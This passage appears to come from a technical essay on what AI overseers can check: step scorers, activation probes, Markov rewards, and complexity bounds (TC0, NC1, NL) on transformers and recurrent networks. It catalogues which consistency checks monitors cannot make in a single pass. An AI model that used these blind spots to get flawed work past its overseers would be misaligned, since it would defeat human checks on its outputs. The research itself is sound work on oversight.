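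A minimum rule accepts a report when every window's score passes the threshold. Every window in $(4,5)$ also appears in a consistent version. Windows containing the first figure appear in $(4,4)$, and windows containing the last figure appear in $(5,5)$. If the rule accepts both consistent versions, all of these windows pass, so it also accepts $(4,5)$. It accepts $(5,4)$ for the same reason.

Overseers that add scores do somewhat better than those that take the minimum when there are more possible figures. For any two different figures $x$ and $y$, $S(x,y) + S(y,x) = S(x,x) + S(y,y)$. An additive overseer that accepts every consistent report must therefore accept $(x,y)$ or $(y,x)$, and so at least half of all inconsistent pairs. It accepts exactly half if it subtracts the last figure from the first and accepts any result that isn't negative. With 1,000 possible figures, an additive overseer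 must accept at least 499,500 of the 999,000 inconsistent pairs, while one that takes the minimum accepts them all.

Two sums are enough to solve the problem. One is the first figure minus the last, and the other is the last minus the first. The overseer accepts when neither is negative, which happens only when the two figures are equal. As in the AND/OR example, a second stage that combines two sums removes the limit.

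### Where the argument stops

The proof requires every score to be independent of at least one of the two figures. If the question states the correct revenue, a scorer that reads the question alongside each window can check each figure against it, so taking the minimum of the scores works.

The proof also fails if the output carries the figure forward. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a chain of reasoning into steps that update an explicit list of variables and their current values. The verifier checks each step against the list as it stands at that point. A value set in step 2 is therefore still available at step 12, and the verifier can catch a mismatch between the two steps without rereading those in between.

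The proof also does not apply to a scorer that reads the whole prefix, meaning everything up to and including the current step. When such a scorer reaches the last page of the report, its input includes both figures, so it can give that page a low score, and a minimum rule then rejects the report. The prefix of the last step is always the complete output, so a step scorer could give every earlier step a 1 and use the last score to judge the whole output. It therefore has the same limits as the network that does the scoring.

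Even a sum of step scores can be a judgment of the whole output. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a way of judging a step by how much the score of the whole prefix changes between the end of the previous step and the end of this one. If $V_t$ is the prefix score after step $t$, and $V_0$ is the score before the first step, the changes add up to

$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_k - V_0.$$

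The sum depends only on the score of the finished output and the starting score.

Razin and colleagues trained another reward model whose score is a sum. Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model, both given everything before it. On the Hamiltonian cycle task, this model reached 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the standard design. But the task was easier than it sounds, because every answer, true or false, listed each point exactly once. The model only had to check that the network joined each point to the next and the last to the first.

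### Errors that surface late

Real step scorers read more than the windowed model allows, but they can't read ahead. Suppose the first page of the report mistakenly gives revenue as 4 million and the last page correctly gives it as 5 million. If the question doesn't mention revenue, a scorer has no reason to mark down the first page when scoring that page. It can only mark down the last page, where the contradiction first appears. The verdict on the report is right, but the low score goes to the wrong page. This matters if the scores are used to reward individual steps or to help a person find the error.

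Wang and colleagues analyze this problem with two tests on each block of reasoning. Let $I_i = 1$ if the question and the accepted blocks before block $i$ support block $i$, and let $O_i = 1$ if block $i$ is a valid basis for block $i+1$. Forward local checking, the standard procedure, stops at the first block with $I_i = 0$. Wang and colleagues prove that two outputs can have the same value of $I_i$ at every block and still differ in where a problem first becomes detectable once $O_i$ is also known, so no rule that uses only the values of $I_i$ can find that place in every output. The theorem does not rule out that a network could find it from the text itself.

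The second test looks only one block ahead, so it would not trace the report's error back to page one. To trace errors that far, Wang and colleagues give a language model the full text and ask it to suggest possible sources. They then rewrite each candidate and check whether the inconsistency disappears.

They compared this method with a forward-only checker on sums arranged in triangles, where errors have more room to spread in larger triangles. On the smallest triangles, the forward checker scored 99.4% and the new method 98.4%. On the largest, the forward checker scored 46.6% and the new method 56.5%. The new method had a smaller advantage on school maths problems, and with one of the four language models both methods located 68.1% of errors. With that model, removing the new method's look-ahead test lowered its share to 58.9%, and removing the final choice among candidate sources lowered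 it further, to 44.9%. Much of the method's success therefore depends on going back over the whole text.

Zhang and colleagues add a second pass in which the scorer reads the steps in reverse order, so it scores each step after reading the ones that follow. A small learned gate then mixes the scores from the two passes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average F1 score for locating the first error rose from 24.6 to 30.2. This F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Averaging two noisy scores often improves accuracy anyway, so some of the gain may not come from reading ahead.

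Forward checking can also be too strict. In the circular document of four lemmas, Lemma 1 cites Lemma 2, which comes later. A scorer that requires each step to follow from earlier ones would reject this document, but it would also reject a sound paper that states its main theorem first and proves the supporting lemmas afterwards.

### Probes as functions of bounded degree

A probe also combines scores, one per token. A linear probe that averages them outputs $w^\top z$, where $z$ is the average of the hidden states. This is a polynomial of degree 1 in the hidden states, and any two texts with the same average hidden state get the same score.

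*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists other ways to combine the token scores, including taking the highest score or the highest average over any window of a fixed length. Because the probe flags texts with high scores, taking the maximum works like the minimum rule for step scorers. A text passes only if no token, or no window, scores above the threshold.

If each hidden state depended only on nearby text, the argument about the two figures would apply to all of these probes. It would also apply to a probe with one attention head, which computes a weighted average

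$$\frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The weight $a_j > 0$ and the value $v_j$ both come from the hidden state of token $j$. The weighted average of the values exceeds a threshold $\theta$ exactly when the sum of token scores $\sum_j a_j (v_j - \theta)$ is positive.

The argument does not cover Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe, which takes the highest token score from each of several heads and adds them. Two heads can check whether the report is consistent, even if each hidden state contains only a token and its position. One head gives a score of 1 to a 4 on the first page or a 5 on the last. The other gives a score of 1 to a 5 on the first page or a 4 on the last. Both give everything else a 0. A consistent report gets a total of 2 and an inconsistent one gets 1. Kramár and colleagues designed the probe for a different purpose, to stop a long text from diluting the signal of a short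 harmful passage.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe by adding products of coordinates. They first average the hidden states into $z$, then compute

$$P_n(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} z_i z_j + \dots,$$

stopping at products of $n$ coordinates. With $n = 1$ this is the linear probe. The degree $n$ limits the probe in the same way that order limits a machine that looks at pictures, with coordinates in place of squares. If the coordinates can be any pattern of zeros and ones, for example, a probe of degree $n$ cannot compute the parity of more than $n$ of them.

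Degree 2 is enough for the report if a layer stores the two figures in separate coordinates, with $+1$ for 5 and $-1$ for 4, because the product of the coordinates is positive exactly when the figures agree. But averaging can make this product very small. If only one token carries each figure in a text of 1,000 tokens, averaging divides each coordinate by 1,000 and the product by a million.

Oldfield and colleagues tested how well their probes detect harmful prompts with four language models. Raising the probes' degree from 1 to 5 improved the F1 score by 0.04 to 1.35 points. Apparently the models' layers had already put most of the useful information into a form that a linear probe can read. We can conclude little about consistency checks from this result, because recognizing a harmful prompt rarely requires comparing distant parts of a text.

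### Properties that earlier layers have already computed

In practice, each hidden state already contains compressed and filtered information from the preceding tokens, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes. If the earlier layers compute whether a drawing is connected and store the answer in one coordinate, a linear probe can detect connectedness by reading that coordinate. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes its probes as measuring only how linearly separable the classes are at a given layer.

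Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, observed this with a property that depends on chains of inference. They trained small transformers to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. They then tested whether a linear probe on the hidden states could identify which intermediate statements were provable. The probe's F1 score rose as they added layers to the transformer. The probe was linear throughout, so the improvement came from the layers beneath it. This held for proofs of up to six rounds of inference, the range used in training. On deeper proofs, models that wrote out their reasoning still did better than models that answered directly.

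A probe can predict whether an answer will be correct without checking the answer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests before the model had written any of it. The probe ranked a random success above a random failure with probability 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction from prompt length alone. Since the code did not exist yet, the probe must have used something that correlates with success, such as the difficulty of the task. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) treats high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has already computed the answer when it is probed, but the accuracy can also come from a correlation like this. An overseer that relies on such a correlation would miss a flaw in the answer to an easy question.

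### What a sum of rewards for single steps can express

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning. An agent moves through states, and in each one it takes an action and receives a *Markov reward*, which depends on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on later ones.

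*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks such a sum can express. The paper defines a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies (rules that assign an action to each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions that an agent goes through). For each definition, it proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

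In one of the paper's examples, there are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action in both states. If the agent visits the states on a fixed schedule, this happens for the same reason as with the report, because the total reward is a function of the first choice plus a function of the second. In another example, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in it. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

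Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Some of the failures are less troubling than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses an example in which no reward can separate two policies because they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so their behavior is identical.

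*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also points out that these limits apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the environment's state space. A larger state space can remove them. If the state also records the direction of the agent's first move, a reward of 1 for every move in that direction expresses the grid task. If the state recorded the entire history, the reward at the last step could depend on any property of the trajectory, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Thirty moves in four possible directions give about $10^{18}$ histories. Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside partly because this growth makes them hard to learn.

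Using several rewards at once also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a list of Markov rewards, each with its own total, that characterizes the set. The two sums that solved the report problem are a small example of this.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks that involve several objectives, sensitivity to risk, or what the agent could have done. Some of these tasks don't concern properties of individual outputs. For example, an overseer that reads one output at a time cannot judge how much results vary across many attempts, even if it reads each output in full.

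When a language model writes text, the state is usually everything written so far. A reward that depends on that state can compare the last page with the first, as can a step scorer that reads the whole prefix. Whether a learned reward makes the comparison correctly depends on what its network can compute from a long input.

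## What a transformer can check in a single pass

Most current overseers use a transformer to read the long input. Any part of the input can affect how a transformer processes any other part, so the proofs about local evidence don't cover it. It is limited instead by the number of operations it can do in sequence, because a single pass goes through the same number of layers whether the input has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that everything such a pass can compute lies in TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve.

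### What one layer does

A transformer first turns each of the $n$ tokens in its input into a list of numbers $h_i$, which depends only on the token and its position $i$. Each layer then replaces all these lists with new ones, in two steps. The attention step computes, for each position, a weighted average of the lists at all positions:

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{s(h_i, h_j)}{Z_i}\, h_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} s(h_i, h_j).$$

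The number $s(h_i, h_j)$ determines how much position $j$ contributes to the average $a_i$. In a standard transformer, it is the exponential of an inner product between learned functions of the two lists. The feed-forward step then applies a small network $f$ to $a_i$ and the old $h_i$ to produce the new $h_i$. A layer usually computes several such averages with different functions $s$, and $f$ receives all of them. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the list at the final position.

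Information moves between positions only through the two sums over $j$. Every other operation takes just a few lists as input.

### Building the circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each list takes up at most $c \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$, which is enough to store a few positions in the text but not a copy of it. A list then has at most $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible values, so a lookup table for any function of a list has polynomially many rows. A circuit of depth 3 can implement any such table, with NOT gates on the input bits, an AND gate for each row, and an OR gate for each output bit.

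A table can't compute the sums over $j$, because they depend on all $n$ lists. They also need majority gates, since even adding up $n$ bits reveals their parity, in the last binary digit of the total. With majority gates, a circuit of some constant depth $d_\oplus$ can add $n$ numbers of this length, rounding as a computer would. The depth needed for one layer is therefore:

| Operation | Method | Depth |
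| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute $s(h_i, h_j)$ for every pair of positions | Table | 3 |
| Add these up to get $Z_i$ | Sum | $d_\oplus$ |
| Divide by $Z_i$ and multiply by $h_j$ | Table | 3 |
| Add up the results to get $a_i$ | Sum | $d_\oplus$ |
| Apply $f$ | Table | 3 |

The circuit processes all positions at the same time, so a longer input makes it wider but no deeper. The initial lists add 3 to the depth, so a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth $3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)d$. For 80 layers, that is $723 + 160\,d_\oplus$ at every input length. The depth is constant and the size is polynomial, so the function is in TC0.

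The tables make the proof short, but they would be impractically large for a real model, whose lists contain thousands of numbers. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, works with the arithmetic instead. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do all the arithmetic a transformer needs. They can add or multiply $n$ numbers, divide one number by another, and find the largest of $n$ numbers. They can also approximate exponentials and square roots by adding up enough terms of a power series.

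### Precision and uniformity

Real transformers store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, instead let the number of bits grow with $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and explain why. An equal average over all the tokens gives each one a weight of $1/n$, which eventually rounds to zero if the number of bits is fixed. This happens beyond about $10^8$ tokens in the standard 16-bit format, about $10^{42}$ in bfloat16, another 16-bit format, and about 2,000 in an 8-bit format. At realistic lengths, 16-bit models can therefore still average over everything they read, and a theory with fixed precision would underestimate what they can compute. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, show that fixed precision confines transformers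 to a class strictly smaller than TC0, in which they cannot even check whether an input is a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones.

More precision doesn't remove the limit either. Chiang proves that transformers stay in TC0 even when their numbers have polynomially many bits. The same holds for exact arithmetic, as long as the final score is always at least $2^{-p(n)}$ from the threshold for some polynomial $p$. Such a model would be impractical, but the result shows that rounding doesn't cause the limit.

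The proof must also rule out families of circuits with answers built in. Each input length has its own circuit, so a family could otherwise solve problems that no program can. The circuit for length $n$ could, for example, output whether the $n$th computer program ever halts. Merrill and Sabharwal exclude such families by showing that one program with memory proportional to $\log n$ can print the circuit for every length. This condition, called *uniformity*, makes it meaningful to compare TC0 with classes of programs such as L and P. Strobl and colleagues describe how later proofs established stricter versions of it, eventually showing that a program can determine any detail of a single gate or wire in time proportional to $\log n$.

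### The limit as a sentence in logic

The uniform version of TC0 also has a description that doesn't mention circuits. It consists of the properties that one sentence of a certain logic can define. The sentence can refer to positions in the text, compare them, and ask which token is at each. It can use "for some position" ($\exists$), "for every position" ($\forall$), and "for at least half of all positions" ($\mathsf{M}$). For texts made of the letters a and b, one such sentence is

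$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{M}j.\,b(j)\ \wedge\ \neg\exists k,\ell.\,\bigl(a(k) \wedge b(\ell) \wedge \ell < k\bigr).$$

One logical sentence built from majority votes requires that at least half the letters are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a. Only a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as "aaabbb", satisfies it. Majority votes can also express exact counts, so another sentence defines balanced brackets by requiring that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any position and that the totals are equal.

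Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every transformer classifier with logarithmic precision is equivalent to a single sentence of this kind, which works for texts of every length. It is hard to see how such a sentence could define circularity, because the sentence is fixed while the chain of citations leading from a lemma back to itself can be longer in some documents than in others. They proved the translation only from transformers to sentences, and they believe that many sentences define properties no transformer can compute.

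It also follows that judging a document in a single pass is, in one sense, no harder than long division. For any such transformer and any input, simple formulas define two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ such that the verdict is one particular binary digit of $a/b$, rounded down.

### Scores, short verdicts and votes

A scalar reward model adds an inner product to the last layer, and comparing its score with a cut-off gives an accept-or-reject verdict. Both operations are in TC0, so the limit applies to the verdict.

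This limit also applies to reward models that only have to rank responses. Razin and colleagues call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if, for every prompt, it scores each correct response at least $\delta$ higher than each incorrect one. Suppose the prompt asks for a set of lemmas with no circular argument. With a verifier, some cut-off score would separate all correct responses from all incorrect ones, however long they are. Comparing each response's score with that cut-off would then detect circular arguments in a single pass. If NL is not contained in TC0, no such reward model exists.

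A step scorer runs the network once for each step, which may mean a thousand passes over one output. But no pass depends on the result of another, so a circuit can run them all in parallel and then take the minimum or product of the scores, which keeps the whole procedure in TC0.

The same limit applies to judges that write only a few tokens, such as the 10-token judges in *SLMJury*. Each new token takes another pass, but a fixed number of passes through a fixed number of layers is still a fixed depth. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to votes among many short attempts. In its task, a model is given a network of two-way links, a starting point and two candidates, and must identify which candidate is connected to the start. A single chain of reasoning of polynomial length solves the task, but unless TC0 contains L, the accuracy of a majority vote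 over polynomially many constant-length chains approaches 50% as the networks grow.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that the bound stops applying when the model can write at length and read its own text back. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes judges that work this way. Unlike models that can only output a score, they can use extra computation on hard cases.

### Which checks fall inside the limit

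The table below lists output properties with examples of checks that depend on them. The "complete" problems are the hardest in their class.

| Output property | Class | Example of a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts and majorities | TC0 | Do most of the cited studies support the conclusion? |
| Parity | TC0 | If a script toggles a security setting many times, is it on at the end? |
| Sums, products and quotients of long numbers | TC0 | Do the totals on an invoice follow from its entries? |
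| Balanced brackets | TC0 | Does every opening bracket in a program have a matching closing one? |
| Final order of five items after a series of swaps | NC1-complete | After a series of exchanges, which of five servers holds the live database? |
| Truth of a formula with all its values filled in | NC1-complete | Does an applicant with known details satisfy a deeply nested eligibility rule? |
| Connection by two-way links | L-complete | Can two offices in a planned computer network reach each other? |
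| Reachability by one-way links, and loops | NL-complete | Does any lemma depend on itself? Can a user's input reach a protected function through a chain of calls? |
| Consequences of if-then rules | P-complete | Does the conclusion follow from the listed facts and rules? |
| Output of a given circuit | P-complete | Does a chip design produce the result its designer states? |

A transformer can't represent any of the last six properties in a single pass unless TC0 equals the class in that property's row. These bounds are conditional because nobody has proved that TC0 differs even from NC1, but most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ.

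A transformer can be able to make one check on a text while another check on the same text is beyond the limit. Chiang's example is a formula such as $(0 \wedge \neg 1) \vee (\neg 0 \wedge 1)$. Transformers can check that such a formula is well formed, which requires only balanced brackets and simple local rules. Deciding whether it is true is beyond the limit because that problem is NC1-complete.

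TC0 is only an upper limit, so a given transformer may be unable to check a property in the first four rows. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the lists $h_i$ can grow polynomially with the input, but in real models the lists have a fixed size. A suitable prompt can partly compensate for this limitation. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that can evaluate any threshold circuit up to a given depth when the circuit is written out in its input. In principle, an overseer's input could include its check written as such a circuit.

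### Following five items through a series of swaps

Suppose a text describes five balls in a row and then a long series of swaps, such as "swap balls 1 and 3, swap balls 3 and 5". The task is to work out where each ball ends up. Mathematicians call this the *word problem* for $S_5$, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five items. The light switch in the parity problem has only two states, and the order of the flips doesn't matter, so counting them is enough. Swaps have to be followed in order, because swapping 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 gives a different result from swapping 3 and 5 first.

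David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is NC1-complete. His proof uses rearrangements to compute an AND. Let $x$ and $y$ be statements that are true or false, and let $\sigma$ and $\tau$ be two rearrangements of the five items. We apply $\sigma$ if $x$ is true, apply $\tau$ if $y$ is true, undo $\sigma$ if $x$ is true, and undo $\tau$ if $y$ is true. The items return to their original order if either statement is false, but can end up in a new order if both are true. With five items, we can choose $\sigma$ and $\tau$ so that each moves all the items around in a single cycle and the net result does too. We can then use that result to build another AND, and so on for as many levels as a formula has. NOT gates require only an extra fixed rearrangement.

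Each level multiplies the number of moves by four, but a balanced formula of length $n$ has only about $\log n$ levels, so the total stays polynomial. With four items or fewer, the construction fails because the moves all cancel after a few levels. The word problem for four items is in TC0.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that several ordinary tasks contain the five-item problem, including running code and tracking who holds which coin in a story. They also prove that tracking a chess game is NC1-complete when the record gives only the starting and ending squares of each move. Their proof uses a sequence of twelve legal moves that swaps the positions of two pieces. The task may be easier if the notation also names the piece, so how hard an output is for an overseer to check can depend on how it is written as well as on what it describes.

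Much of the tracking that code requires is easier than this. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts variable updates by difficulty. Assigning a new value (`x = 4`) is easier than changing a value based on itself (`x = x + 5`, wrapping around at some maximum), and swapping two variables' values is hardest. The paper proves that an idealized transformer with logarithmic precision can track the first two kinds of update over sequences of any length, but cannot do the same for swaps unless TC0 = NC1.

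The paper also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on long lists of updates. All four did well with plain assignments, but on exchanges and on updates like `x = x + 5`, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The TC0 bound might help explain the failure on exchanges, but not the other failure, because updates like `x = x + 5` are inside TC0.

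Merrill and colleagues trained small models on rearrangements of five items, and the transformers needed more layers for longer sequences, as the theory predicts. But the transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences in another system with the same number of states, 60, whose word problem is in TC0. Either those transformers couldn't represent a solution that TC0 circuits can, or training didn't find it.

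### Why parity no longer matters

Parity was the hardest possible property for Minsky and Papert's machines, but the table lists it as easy for transformers. A property's order is the number of inputs a single test must read at once, while the TC0 bound concerns how many operations must happen in sequence. An attention step reads all $n$ positions at once, so high order is no obstacle. The AND/OR example, in which two majority votes must both succeed, also has unbounded order and is trivial for a transformer.

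Connectivity is difficult under both theories, but for different reasons. It is at least as hard as following swaps, because we can turn any series of swaps into a wiring diagram. The diagram has a row of five points for the starting order and another row after each swap. Wires join each ball's point in one row to its point in the next, so finding where a ball ends up means finding which point in the last row is connected to its starting point.

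With two wires instead of five, each step either crosses them or doesn't, and the diagram computes the parity of the crossings. Huffman's proof that connectedness has high order uses this idea. Two wires already make the problem too hard for a perceptron, but a transformer can count the crossings and only has difficulty once there are five wires.

Every property of bounded order is in TC0, if we ignore uniformity, because a weighted sum of small tests is a shallow threshold circuit. So transformers as a class can get past many of the limits in *Perceptrons*. The limits that remain are less certain than Minsky and Papert's, which were proved outright.

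### Recurrent networks

An obvious response is to use a network that reads the text in order and updates a memory as it goes. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba appear to do this. They update a state $h_i$ at each token by

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the current input and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. But Merrill and colleagues prove that S4 and Mamba are also limited to TC0. Writing out the recurrence gives

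$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\bigr) B_j x_j,$$

so the state is a sum of products that a circuit can compute all at once. In S4, the matrix $A$ is the same at every step, and the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, the matrices are diagonal, and the product is a list of ordinary products of numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both.

Designers choose these forms so that a computer can process many tokens at once, which makes training on huge amounts of text affordable. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and call this the *parallelism tradeoff*.

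One solution is to let each token determine a full matrix $A_i$. The matrix can then rearrange the state's entries, and multiplying the matrices tracks the swaps. A single layer of this kind solves the five-item problem at every length, and a computer can still multiply the matrices in about $\log n$ rounds by combining neighboring ones in pairs.

Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that some recent language models combine with attention, has a cheaper version. Its matrices have the form $I - \beta k k^\top$, apart from a scaling factor, where $k$ is a list of numbers computed from the token. If $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 2$, this matrix is

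$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which exchanges two entries. If designers restrict $\beta$ to at most 1, as in the original form, the closest the layer can get is to average the two entries, which loses track of which was which. Allowing $\beta$ up to 2 gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue, and Gated DeltaNet can then follow any system with a fixed, finite number of states. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), a related design called DeltaProduct gains further tracking ability by applying several such updates per token.

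Grazzi and colleagues concluded earlier that the restricted form can't compute parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* points out that their proof assumes exact multiplication, and constructs a restricted network that computes parity by exploiting rounding.

Small models trained on state tracking mostly behave as the theory predicts. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a recurrent model with negative eigenvalues and a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers both stayed nearly perfect at every length tested, while a transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained models with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 updates that included exchanges. The transformers didn't fully learn the task even at those lengths. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned it and kept working up to about ten times the training length.

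Ordinary language-model training has not produced the same ability. Without task-specific training, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid scored at chance on the exchange task at every length, even though its recurrent layers can represent the task. Adding a recurrent layer to an already trained model may be more practical. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) describes one placed on top of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter language model. After training, it could follow state changes described in up to 25 sentences of ordinary English.

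The other option is to apply a nonlinear function at every update, as older recurrent networks do. No simple product can then summarize the updates, so these networks are much harder to run in parallel, but they can compute more. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that one such layer with logarithmic precision solves an L-complete connectivity problem, provided the links arrive in a suitable order. It also shows that these networks can't compute anything outside L. Detecting circular lemmas is NL-complete, so these networks can't do it in a single pass unless L = NL.

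## Which lower bounds are proved and which rest on assumptions

Most of the limits on single-pass overseers hold only if TC0 is smaller than some other class, which nobody has proved. A few limits on transformers need no such assumption, but most of these apply to simplified models, such as single-layer networks. The one that covers ordinary multi-layer language models is proved only for enormously long inputs.

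### Attention that copies one position

An ordinary attention step averages over all positions. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, also studied *hard attention*, which copies the list of numbers at the highest-scoring position, or at the earliest of these if there is a tie. Hahn proved that a transformer with hard attention cannot compute parity, however much information each list holds.

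The proof fixes a small fraction of the input bits so that the output depends on very few of the others. Suppose an attention head gives every 1 a higher score than every 0. If the first bit is a 1, the head copies the first position, and no other bit can affect the result. Hahn did something similar for all the heads, one layer at a time. In any long enough string, fixing at most 10% of the bits can make the output depend on at most $c$ of the rest, where $c$ doesn't grow with the length. Flipping any of the remaining bits changes the parity but not the output.

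The same method shows that hard attention can't check whether brackets are balanced. It doesn't rule out hard attention checking properties like "the string contains no zeros", because a single zero makes the property false and an attention head can attend to it.

With the soft attention that real models use, the influence of any one symbol fades as the input gets longer. If the attention scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no position gets a weight above $e^{2B}/n$. For $B = 2$ and a million tokens, that is about 0.00005. If the rest of the network is smooth, flipping one bit changes the final score by at most a constant divided by $n$, even after several layers. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so the final scores of odd and even strings get closer together as the strings get longer. The scores can still differ, which is why Chiang and Cholak could construct a transformer that recognizes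 parity.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) remark in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that Hahn's limits seem to matter only for unrealistically long inputs. They looked for a limit that appears with shorter inputs, on a task closer to what people use language models for.

### Looking up the result of a lookup

Suppose a document lists the author of each of $n$ reports, then the employer of each of $n$ authors. The last line names a report X, and a single attention layer has to output the employer of X's author at the position of X. This task is *function composition*, because the answer is $f(g(X))$, where $g$ gives the author of each report and $f$ gives the employer of each author. Assume for now that there are also $n$ possible employers.

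The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange when each holds part of an input. Faye has the list of employers, Grace has the list of authors, and Xavier has to answer the question. All three know X. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other.

Any attention layer that does the task gives them a way to do it too. For each head, the attention step at the position of X computes

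$$y = \frac{F + G + E}{F' + G' + E'}.$$

Here $F$ is the part of the weighted sum that comes from Faye's tokens, and $F'$ is the total weight of those tokens. $G$ and $G'$ are the same quantities for Grace's tokens, and $E$ and $E'$ for the question. Faye can compute $F$ and $F'$ from her own list and X. $F$ is $d$ numbers and $F'$ is one, so with $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, her message takes $H(d+1)p$ bits. Grace sends her own sums, and Xavier adds up the weighted sums, divides by the total weight, and applies the rest of the layer.

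There are $n^n$ possible lists of employers. If Faye's message has fewer than $n \log_2 n$ bits, there are fewer possible messages than lists, so two different lists $f$ and $f'$ produce the same message. They must disagree about some author $z$. If $z$ wrote X, Xavier receives identical messages in both cases and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of the lists. A layer can therefore be right about every document only if

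$$H(d+1)p \ge n \log_2 n.$$

With four authors and four employers, for example, there are $4^4 = 256$ lists, and Faye needs 8 bits.

Faye knows X but not who wrote it. If the question named the author, she could send that author's employer, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. An attention layer can do this by giving the sentence about that author a much higher score than the others. In function composition, the layer gets the author's name only from the attention step itself, after the scores are set.

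### How many authors are too many

For a layer with 32 heads that each produce 128 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, Faye's message has $32 \times 129 \times 16 = 66{,}048$ bits. With 5,334 authors, $n \log_2 n$ is about 66,040, so the bound does not rule the layer out. With 5,335, it is about 66,054, so the layer must get some document wrong. The table gives the corresponding figures for a smaller and a larger layer.

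| Heads | Numbers per head | Bits per number | Size of Faye's message | Authors needed to guarantee an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 64 | 16 | 12,480 bits | 1,218 |
| 32 | 128 | 16 | 66,048 bits | 5,335 |
| 128 | 128 | 16 | 264,192 bits | 18,625 |

At ten tokens per sentence, a document with 5,335 authors and 5,335 reports has about 107,000 tokens, well within the 256,000-token cap that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example.

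Peng and colleagues prove that, for random lists, the layer's error rate is at least $R/(3n \log_2 n)$, where $R$ is the number of bits by which the message falls short. With 10,000 authors, the 32-head layer needs about 132,900 bits and has 66,048, so it gets at least 17% of questions wrong. Faye could use her bits to send the employers of about half the authors, so no argument that only counts bits can prove an error rate much above 50%. An actual layer would probably do worse, since a weighted sum is a poor way to encode a list.

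The numbers also depend on how varied the answers are. With only two possible employers, Faye's list contains $n$ bits of information, and the 32-head layer isn't guaranteed to fail until there are 66,049 authors.

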